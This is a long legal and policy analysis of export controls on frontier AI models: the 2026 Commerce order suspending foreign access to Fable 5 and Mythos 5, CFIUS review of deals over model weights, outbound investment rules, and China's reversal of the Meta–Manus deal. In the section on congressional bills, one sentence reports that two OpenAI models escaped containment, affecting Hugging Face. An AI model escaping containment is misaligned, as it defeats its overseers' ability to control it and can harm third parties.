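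The order may have had another motive. Semafor reported that officials were concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a similar report that a China-linked group had gained access, but notes that it relied on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. An export control would suit a concern about who had access much better than a concern about a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak on Fable 5 in the United States without needing a license under the letter.

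Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could apply. Under an incremental test, it restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, while under a capability test, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic was arguing for the incremental test. The case for the capability test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. Hoefer adds that the capability test is easier to administer, so agencies could come to use it without anyone having chosen it.

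The moving threshold in ECCN 4E091 was a version of the incremental test. Lutnick gave no sign in June of having compared Fable 5 with anything. Four House members, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the ability in question was unique to one model and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

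The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, but the government disclosed so little of its evidence that the suspicion was hard to dismiss.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let lawyers check its legal basis. Lutnick relied on one regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and one statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

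The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, allows BIS to require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user of certain countries. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

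The definition of a military-intelligence *use* is narrow. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing items on certain US military lists, in support of a foreign military intelligence body. An agency's use of Fable 5 to look for flaws in a bank's software might not qualify. The government would do better to rely on the *user*, since the regulation also covers the risk that an item will reach Russia's GRU or a similar organization, wherever it operates. A Russian officer with a false identity could plausibly have opened a Fable 5 account.

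The order's breadth is harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick cited a provision about a defined set of countries and then restricted foreigners everywhere. The best defense is that a user in Canada could pass access on to someone in Russia, but the same is true of almost any online service. If that risk were enough, BIS could treat every foreign sale of such services as a "specific export".

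Under the same regulation, BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. A Canadian hospital and a Chinese intelligence contractor would therefore have faced the same presumption. Lutnick restored access by removing the license requirement, first for named organizations and then for everyone.

The statute concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), a Reuters story, cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a person that a license is required, which closely matches what Lutnick did.

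The power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for an interagency process and a public comment period. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. No public record shows that they followed this process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

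Congress tied interim controls to technology that agencies had already identified, although it could have let officials impose them sooner. That choice weakens an argument a government lawyer could make, that an interim control is pointless if officials must finish a slow process first. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process, but they cited the paragraph on levels of control instead of the one that requires public comment.

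Lutnick didn't need both provisions, because the military-intelligence regulation might support some version of the order even if the statutory argument failed. But both apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the government also had to show that letting a foreigner use a model was one of these.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives a few paragraphs of text while the model's weights stay on the servers. To call this an export, the government would have to identify what item left the United States.

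Nothing crosses a border when a French user is in Boston, so the government would have to show a deemed export, which requires a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. The Boston user never sees Fable 5's weights, architecture or code.

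Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model a release.

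Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

Weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff and any foreign customer or partner due to receive them.

The government could also have targeted dangerous outputs. The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might count as technology, and the user would certainly have received it. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick named the models, not any category of answer, and didn't say which controlled items the answers would help someone make. It adds that answers nobody has generated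 yet provide at most potential access.

If outputs were the real concern, the answer to the legal question would depend on how well Fable 5's filters worked, which was disputed. A ban on all foreign use might be a reasonable precaution if the filters often let dangerous answers through, but it would be hard to justify if they worked as well as Anthropic said.

The order as written covered the third target, any access at all, where the government's position is weakest. Rozenshtein, who doubts that remote use is an export, takes the House's passage of a remote access bill in January 2026 as a sign that lawmakers saw a gap in the law. The bill is some evidence of a gap, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

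Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", while Harvard Law Review called its backing "novel and uncertain". Their views are closer than these quotes suggest, because Rozenshtein was writing on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, and was judging only the general framework, in which BIS can send a letter and can control technology. He shared the doubt about remote use, and both regard weights as the natural subject of such a control. On these arguments, BIS would have a fairly strong legal basis for using a letter to stop a foreign transfer of closed weights, at least where it could point to a real risk of diversion to military intelligence. Its basis for stopping a foreigner from using a chatbot was much weaker.

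Harvard Law Review also considers whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have worked better. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so restricting access would be less of a problem. But the sanctions law exempts informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The developer's own foreign staff

Some of Anthropic's employees work directly with weights, and the deemed export rule fits them much better than it fits customers. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California who opens or copies a weights file has probably received controlled technology. An engineer who has permission to open the file but never does may not have, given BIS's view of potential access. A developer would therefore have to know which employees had opened or copied which files.

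Lutnick's June 12 letter had no exemption for permanent employees like the one that accompanied ECCN 4E091. Rozenshtein warned that the order might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. He argued that a lasting control of this kind would make it very difficult for American laboratories to hire foreign specialists.

Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. Read literally, the exemption meant that the Indian engineer could work on Mythos 5 without a license but for four more days still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Enforcement was unlikely, but the discrepancy shows how awkward it is to control weights by product name.

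Customers had a similar problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models and work out which foreign employees could use them, directly or indirectly. A coding program that automatically switches to the newest model could put an employer in breach without anyone choosing that model.

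### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the firm is American but has Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

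Legion argued that no statute gave the Commerce Department this power. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this argument the most consequential part of the case because the Supreme Court applied the doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

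A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the order. No ruling in the case has been widely reported, and its current status is unclear. The withdrawal probably made most of Legion's requests moot. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and courts sometimes accept that argument. Unless a court decides this case or a later one, whether access is an export remains unsettled.

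### What the shutdown cost

Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of customers' losses. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure doesn't show how many depended on it three days after launch, and customers could switch to the company's older models. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It was seeking an injunction and so had every reason to use such words, though it's easy to believe that a small software company suffered when its developers lost their main tool.

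Allied governments lost access too. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when they went offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered from the loss. In these cases, an order meant to protect American security hindered allies' defensive work.

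The political reaction is better documented than the economic harm. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the European Union to secure its own AI. Rasser argues that unpredictable shutdowns push foreign companies and governments toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. There is little evidence yet that anyone has switched for this reason. European politicians were calling for independence from American technology long before June 2026, so it's hard to say how much the shutdown added to those calls.

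The order gave foreign customers a practical reason to want their own copy of a model's weights. If more buyers ask for copies, the government will have more weight transfers to worry about.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act is the bill that most directly addresses the legal gap. It would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, but the wording isn't limited to chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it was still pending in August, and no later vote has been widely reported.

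If the act became law, BIS would have a much better answer to the argument that using a model is not an export. The act wouldn't by itself specify which models BIS should control, or settle whether Lutnick had skipped the required process for emerging technologies.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped containment in an incident that affected the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the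 Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm.

Such a law would give the government explicit power to order a shutdown without using export rules as a pretext. It wouldn't help much with a sale of weights, because a developer can't shut down a copy that a buyer already holds. Neither chamber is reported to have voted on it.

Rasser wants Congress to go further and create an independent agency to review advanced models. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then order a temporary remedy, ranging from a patch and closer monitoring to an emergency shutdown, and would have to give the company a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

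The usual objection is that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that in June one company's private report to a cabinet secretary got another company's product shut down, with no independent check. Staffing may be a harder problem. CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 employees, though it has carried out more than 40 evaluations. An agency that had tested a model before release could check a new claim about it much faster than one that had not.

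## When US investment screening reaches a deal over model weights

A foreign company that buys an AI developer may not need an export license, because the weights can stay on a server in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) exists to review such purchases. It is much less useful when a foreign company wants a copy of the weights without owning the developer.

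The Treasury Secretary chairs CFIUS, whose nine members include the secretaries of defense, energy and commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The committee considers only national security, not a deal's effect on jobs or competition.

### Which deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, whatever the industry. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the buyer promises not to use it. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* reproduces an example from the regulations, 31 C.F.R. part 800, in which CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of half the voting shares of an American firm even though the company agrees not to vote them for ten years.

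A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended the committee's authority to some stakes too small to give the investor control. The target must be a sensitive business, which the regulations call a TID US business (for technology, infrastructure and data). The investor must also gain something beyond a financial interest, such as access to important nonpublic technical information, a right to sit in on board meetings, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data. There is no general minimum stake, so 4 percent is enough if the investor can send an observer to the board.

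To be a TID US business, a company has to make a "critical technology", run certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data, which usually means data on more than a million people in listed categories such as health or finances. Developing AI isn't enough by itself, but the developer of a popular chatbot might qualify through its data even if its model doesn't count as a critical technology.

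Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because CFIUS won't normally reopen a deal it has cleared (a "safe harbor"), but it can review an unreported deal years later. *Mandatory declarations*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires companies to file if an investor with substantial foreign government ownership is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID US business. They must also file if the target makes a critical technology that it would need US government permission to export to the investor or to certain of the investor's owners. The filing is due 30 days before the deal closes. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $5 million, the value of the transaction or the value of the investor's interest, whichever is greatest.

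### From filing to decision

The parties can submit a declaration, a short form that CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances, and the President has 15 days to decide on any case it refers. A notice that goes through every stage can take up to 120 days, a long wait for a developer whose model may lose its lead within a year. Companies that need longer often withdraw and refile, which restarts the review period.

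If CFIUS finds a risk, it usually tries to negotiate conditions before it considers asking for a prohibition. Several of the conditions it imposed in 2025 would suit model weights. It could let a foreign company buy the hypothetical developer if the weights stay in US facilities, on networks separate from the buyer's, and only authorized people can access them. It could also transfer the buyer's voting rights to American proxies. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* notes that CFIUS named proxy agreements in its annual report for the first time this year. A buyer that mainly wants profits could accept these terms, since it doesn't need a copy of the weights to make money from them.

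The President can block a deal, or order the buyer to sell, if there is credible evidence of a threat to national security and no other law provides adequate power to deal with it. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 such orders since 1990. None concerned an AI developer, and two were never enforced.

Intervening years after a deal closes may be too late to protect model weights. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American video equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. Kirkland & Ellis reports that Suirui failed to comply and that the Justice Department sued. A forced sale can return a factory to American owners after five years, but it would not undo the copying of model weights, which the buyer of an AI developer could do in its first week.

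### The 2025 caseload

CFIUS reviewed 347 transactions in 2025, according to its latest annual report. Parties submitted 207 as notices and 140 as declarations, and 51 of the declarations were mandatory. These figures count a deal again each time the parties refile it.

| Outcome in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations cleared | 92 |
| Declarations that led to a request for a full notice | 36 |
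| Notices that went to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned | 10 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

CFIUS gives no separate figures for AI in the report and doesn't discuss AI as a separate risk. Its examples of advanced technology are cybersecurity, semiconductors and biotechnology. An AI developer might appear in its statistics as a software publisher (20 notices), a computer systems design firm (20) or a research and development service (12), alongside many companies unrelated to AI. The report doesn't show how many deals involved model weights. CFIUS must also keep its cases confidential, so the public seldom learns of one unless the companies or the President announces it.

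CFIUS gained more technical staff in 2025, when the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis with scientists and engineers who examine the technology in a deal. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) expects this to bring closer questioning in AI cases, which would help officials judge what an investor could learn from a developer's files. But the office can only examine deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction, which for AI companies depends partly on another agency's list.

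### How the export control list affects who must file

CFIUS doesn't keep its own list of critical technologies. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* covers military items, certain nuclear items and dangerous biological agents. It also covers items on the Commerce Department's control list that the department controls under an international agreement or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. The last category is emerging and foundational technology controlled under section 1758 of the 2018 export control law.

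The definition became more important in 2020, when the Treasury changed the test for mandatory filing. According to the rule on GovInfo, the test now depends on whether the target would need government authorization to export its technology to the investor, rather than on the target's industry. A change to the control list can therefore change who has to file with CFIUS, even if the investment rules stay the same.

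BIS listed closed model weights under ECCN 4E091 for regional stability reasons, which made the weights a critical technology and their developer a TID US business. Because the entry required an export license for every country, almost any foreign buyer of the hypothetical developer would have had to file.

The filing requirement was sometimes stricter than the export control. Suppose the Tokyo bank from the earlier example wanted to buy the developer instead of a copy of the weights. License exception AIA would have let the bank receive the weights without an export license. But CFIUS counts only a few license exceptions when it decides whether filing is mandatory, and AIA was not one of them, so the bank would have had to file. A qualifying British or Canadian buyer would not have had to file, because CFIUS excuses "excepted investors" from a few close allies. CFIUS could still have reviewed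 that purchase.

The Commerce Department promised not to enforce the rule, but exports covered by it still legally required authorization. Because the CFIUS test depends on whether an export *would require* authorization, a cautious investor in a leading AI developer had reason to file until BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026. CFIUS normally applies the list as it stood when the parties signed a binding agreement, so a deal signed on November 18 would still fall under the old list even if it closed in 2027.

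Removing the entry reduced the committee's power over minority stakes and its power to require filings, but not its power over full acquisitions, which extends to every US business. Some AI developers will remain TID US businesses for other reasons, such as writing encryption software that is on the control list. However, that software often won't make filing mandatory, because the license exception for encryption is one that CFIUS takes into account.

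The removal of ECCN 4E091 may also give CFIUS more reason to use its own powers in the deals it reviews. CFIUS can close a case without conditions when another law deals adequately with the risk. While the control was in force, officials could argue that BIS would stop a new foreign owner from sending the weights to its home country. Without it, they would have a stronger case for putting that restriction in a mitigation agreement.

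### Whether an interim control would restore the link

The interim control power that Lutnick cited in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic comes from section 1758. CFIUS's definition of critical technologies includes those "controlled under section 1758", so on a plain reading an interim control would make the named model a critical technology and its developer a TID US business. If the control required an export license for every foreign person, as Lutnick's letter did, most foreign investors would have to file with CFIUS.

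BIS has taken a similar view of section 1758 in general. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* summarizes a 2022 proposal in which BIS explained that technologies identified under the section are critical technologies whether officials call them emerging or foundational. But there is no public sign that agencies had identified the two models before the June letter, and an investor could argue that a control imposed without that step isn't valid under section 1758.

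The statute, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, poses a second problem. Agencies may identify a technology under section 1758 only if it isn't already a critical technology under the other categories. ECCN 4E091 was still on the control list in June, so if the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met its description, they were already critical technologies, and section 1758 was arguably the wrong power to use on them. BIS removed this obstacle for future letters when it deleted the entry.

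The letter's other legal basis, the rule on military-intelligence users, wouldn't restore the link, because applying that rule to an item doesn't put the item on the control list or bring it under section 1758.

No known court ruling or public CFIUS guidance settles these questions. Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel for the Commerce Department to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, so there is little precedent. Companies also can't get a binding answer in advance, because CFIUS doesn't issue advisory opinions on mandatory filing, even through its new consultation portal (Paul, Weiss, *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*, 2026).

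The plain reading seems better for an interim control that officials have imposed properly. Such a control would still be a poor substitute for a list entry, because one developer's investors would have to file while a rival with an equally capable model could take foreign money without a filing. The duty would also end when the letter did, which in Anthropic's case was after 18 days.

### Four deals over the hypothetical model

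Suppose the state-owned technology company in Abu Dhabi approaches the hypothetical developer in December 2026. The weights are no longer on the control list, no interim control applies, and the developer makes no other critical technology.

**A minority stake.** The Abu Dhabi company offers to buy 10 percent of the developer, with access to its unpublished training methods but no board seat. A year earlier, CFIUS could have reviewed this deal and the parties would have had to file, because ECCN 4E091 made the weights a critical technology. Now CFIUS probably can't review it. Even if the developer is a TID US business because of its users' personal data, access to the training methods may not be enough to allow a review. The regulations define the relevant technical information as information about critical technologies or critical infrastructure, and the weights are neither. If the developer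 is such a business, adding a board observer's seat would let CFIUS review the deal.

A deal for a copy of the weights and nothing else closely resembles an example in the regulations, in which a foreign company buys proprietary software from an American business without customer lists, staff or other assets. CFIUS can't review that purchase, because software alone isn't a business. In the next example, the buyer also gets the customer lists, trademarks, domain names and advertising material, and CFIUS can review that purchase.

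For model weights, this test is almost backwards as a measure of risk. Including the brand and the customer list would make an otherwise unreviewable sale reviewable, though they would add little to what a foreign military could do with the model. The test makes sense for a committee that reviews the ownership of businesses, but a well-advised buyer who wants only the model's abilities can avoid review by leaving the trademarks out of the deal.

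CFIUS also can't review a license agreement alone. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are not covered control transactions* gives the example of an American maker of armored personnel carriers that has developed important production technology. A foreign company negotiates an agreement to manufacture with that technology, and CFIUS can review neither the agreement nor the transfer of the technology. By the same reasoning, it couldn't review a license for a language model. But if the license gave the Abu Dhabi company a veto over the developer's other customers or its next model, CFIUS might find that the company had acquired control by contract.

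In several deals, American technology companies have licensed an AI startup's models and hired its team. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the company for a license to its models. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.AI later that year. The buyers were American, so CFIUS had no role, but a foreign company could copy the structure.

The examples in the regulations support different conclusions here. In another armored vehicle example, the foreign company contracts to take over the production facilities, customer lists, technology and staff. CFIUS can review the deal because together these make up a US business. It can also review a deal in which the buyer gets a manufacturer's assets, employees and know-how a week after production stopped. But in a different example, a foreign company starts a new American operation by hiring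 people, buying supplies and purchasing the necessary technology. CFIUS can't review that because the company hasn't bought an existing business.

The outcome would probably depend on what remained of the developer. If 150 of its 200 employees moved to the Abu Dhabi company's new California office with a copy of the weights, and the developer closed its product, CFIUS would have a good argument that a business had changed hands. The argument would be weak if 15 researchers left and the developer kept serving its customers. In a comparable case in 2024, British competition officials decided that they could review Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team and licensing of its technology as a merger. That decision doesn't bind CFIUS, but it shows that a regulator can treat a group of employees and a license agreement as a business.

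CFIUS also has jurisdiction over any arrangement that the parties designed to evade review, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). This would help CFIUS if emails showed that the parties first planned an acquisition and then split it into a license agreement and job offers. It would help less if the buyer had only ever wanted the model and the people who understood it.

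### Why license agreements fall outside

Congress considered giving CFIUS power over technology transfers that involved no investment. In November 2017, Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced the bill that became the 2018 investment law. Their version would have let CFIUS review cases where an American critical technology company contributed both intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person, through a joint venture or any other arrangement except an ordinary customer relationship. Because the provision required both, it might not have covered a copy of a model provided without support.

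The bill's supporters argued that Chinese companies were using joint ventures and license agreements to get technology they could no longer buy through acquisitions. They considered export controls a poor defense because officials had to list a technology before they could block its export, and the newest technologies were the least likely to be listed. CFIUS could instead look at the whole relationship, including the know-how that engineers pass on in person and the partner's ties to its government.

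IBM and other technology companies objected that the clause would cover thousands of routine commercial deals. They said export controls already governed technology transfers more precisely, by specifying the item and the destination. An American company would have to wait for CFIUS before signing with a foreign partner, while its German or Japanese competitor could sign immediately. The concern about volume was reasonable, because CFIUS received 237 notices in 2017 and even 1,000 license agreements a year would have multiplied its work several times over.

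Congress dropped the clause and passed section 1758 in a companion export control law. The section required agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and BIS to control their export. Any technology controlled under the section would also become a critical technology for CFIUS. Industry avoided a review of its contracts, and the bill's supporters got a promise that the control list would keep up with new technology.

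BIS's web page *Emerging Technology Division* lists the resulting controls, which don't include model weights. The United States adopted 46 of them by agreement with other countries and imposed one alone. Of the 46, 24 cover precursor chemicals and four cover marine toxins. The rest include controls on chip design software, space equipment and instruments for making peptides.

The single unilateral control, which BIS imposed in January 2020, restricted software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial images. BIS asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to adopt it too. They didn't reach consensus, and the American control expired in January 2023.

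Critics complained early that BIS was moving too slowly. In June 2021 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that BIS had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" under the law, according to Torres Trade Law. BIS's record looks better by the standard of industry, which prefers controls that allies share. Those controls are harder to get around and don't put American companies at a disadvantage, but they take years to negotiate. BIS also used its general powers to restrict advanced chips and, in ECCN 4E091, model weights, so the section 1758 list doesn't show everything it did.

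For license agreements over weights, though, the bargain has not delivered what Congress was promised. It left these deals to export controls, but the only list entry that named model weights went unenforced for 22 months and then came off the list. BIS has published no finding that weights don't need a standing control, though officials may have concluded this, and it would be a legitimate result of the process Congress created. A foreign company can now sign a license agreement for an advanced closed-weight model without a routine review by either agency. The remaining controls are embargoes, restrictions on particular recipients and end uses, and a letter from BIS if it hears of the deal in time.

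The 2017 clause may still have been a mistake, because it would have covered far more than a few leading AI models and might have overwhelmed CFIUS with ordinary contracts. A power to review only license agreements that transfer closed weights above some threshold would produce few cases, because few companies have such weights, and would answer most of IBM's objection. Choosing the threshold would still be a problem.

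CFIUS collects little evidence that could show whether the gap matters. The law requires agencies to assess whether foreign governments or companies have a coordinated strategy for acquiring American critical technology firms. For 2025 they looked at mergers and acquisitions and, by their own account, did not try to evaluate "licensing, contracting, or other arrangements". CFIUS must also describe any technologies its chair has recommended for the section 1758 process. The 2025 report mentions this duty but describes no such technologies.

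According to Covington, a White House science and technology strategy from August 2026 calls for expanding CFIUS's jurisdiction over critical technology, in consultation with Congress. The strategy's list of critical and emerging technologies includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". The list sets out priorities, and being on it doesn't make AI a critical technology under the CFIUS regulations.

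### American investment in Chinese AI

The United States also screens outbound investment. Since January 2, 2025, Treasury rules (31 C.F.R. part 850) have restricted American investment in Chinese companies, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, that develop certain chips, quantum technologies and AI systems. The rules forbid some deals. For others, the American investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing, according to Dechert.

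For AI, much depends on how many operations developers used to train the system:

| Training operations | Consequence for an American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23, if not already prohibited | Notification required |

Some uses trigger the rules at any scale. For example, the Treasury prohibits investment in AI systems designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance purposes.

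The hypothetical model took 2×10^26 operations to train, 20 times the general threshold for a prohibition. An American fund couldn't knowingly buy shares in a Shanghai laboratory developing a model that large, but the outbound rules don't stop the American developer from licensing the finished weights to the same laboratory. When the Treasury began work on the rules in 2023, it said it didn't intend to cover intellectual property licensing, because its concern was investment and the expertise that comes with it. Leaving technology transfers to export controls was sensible then, but the result is hard to defend while the control list has no entry for weights. The rules firmly prohibit investment that helps a Chinese company train such a model, yet the trained model is subject only to the remaining end-use and recipient restrictions.

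The outbound rules treat contributing the weights to a joint venture differently. They apply when an American company enters a joint venture anywhere in the world with a Chinese partner, knowing that the venture will develop a restricted AI system, even if the American company contributes no cash. If the developer supplied its weights and the Shanghai laboratory supplied chips and staff, forming the venture could be a prohibited transaction.

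Coverage depends mainly on the word "develop", which the regulations define to include design and substantive modification. A venture that retrained the hypothetical model for new purposes would probably qualify, because training the resulting system would have taken more than 10^25 operations, even though the American company carried out most of them earlier. If the venture only ran the finished model and sold access to it, the American company could argue that the venture developed nothing. The regulations don't settle that case, although the weights matter most there because the partner receives a model that needs no further work.

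Under its joint venture examples, CFIUS can act only if the American partner contributes assets that amount to a US business and the foreign partner could control that business through the venture. A file of weights on its own would fail this test for the same reason that a software purchase does.

Congress put the outbound program into statute in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write new regulations, and the current ones apply until then. Dechert lists the main additions as high-performance computing, hypersonic systems and five more countries: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government. A joint venture with the company in Abu Dhabi would normally remain outside the program, unless its ownership involved one of the listed countries.

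## How China, Britain and Europe screen AI sales and license agreements

CFIUS can't review a license agreement that gives a foreign customer no ownership or control. China, Britain and at least one EU country have laws that can stop such an agreement. Officials have used these laws on only a handful of technology deals, and none is known to have centered on the weights of a leading closed-weight model.

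### China's order to undo the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the business for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

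On paper, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, and little of the business was still in China by then. According to an analysis by the legal publisher Chambers, engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company followed in about 2023, and in mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees there. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus would also end its services and operations in China.

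The NDRC used China's investment screening rules, which took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that a foreign investor must file before taking control of a business in certain fields, including key technologies and important information technology products. Control can mean holding a majority of the shares or having material influence over the target's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The three stages of review can take 105 business days, and officials can extend the third stage.

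According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, an investor can acquire influence over a company through contracts as well as shares. A license agreement that let the customer direct the developer's research might therefore trigger a review, but an ordinary agreement to use a finished model probably wouldn't.

The harder legal step was treating the purchase of a Singapore company as an investment in China. Chambers points to the Foreign Investment Law, which covers foreigners who invest in China "directly or indirectly". Manus's research had begun in Beijing, and its founder still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. The NDRC also called the target the Manus "project", which the law firm O'Melveny takes as a sign that officials were looking at the underlying business rather than the legal entities.

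This account is a reconstruction, because the decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Chinese law doesn't allow an appeal against it. Founders can learn from the case that moving the headquarters and most of the staff a few months before a sale isn't enough to escape review, but not how early a company must leave China.

### Why China didn't use export controls

In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would check the deal against several sets of rules, including those on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. Geopolitechs says many lawyers and policy watchers expected China to use export controls.

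One likely reason it didn't is that no entry in its control list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, clearly fitted. Chambers notes that the entry on AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and that public information doesn't show whether any of Manus's technology met that description.

Manus may not have had valuable weights to control. Its chief scientist said in 2025 that the product ran on Anthropic's Claude and modified versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta was mostly buying a team, a customer base and the software that made other companies' models work together. Investment review suits that kind of purchase better than a list of technologies does.

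Zhou puts more weight on export controls and thinks officials were worried about the transfer of algorithms and system designs developed in China. He also mentions data, skilled staff and the advantage a big American company would gain. This is plausible, but Zhou too is inferring the officials' motives.

### Five months inside Meta

Meta had not waited for Chinese approval. Quartz (2026) reported that former Manus employees were already working at Meta's Singapore offices when the order came. The two founders were in China, where officials had called them to meetings in March, and Reuters' sources said the founders could not leave. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described this restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the Commerce Ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

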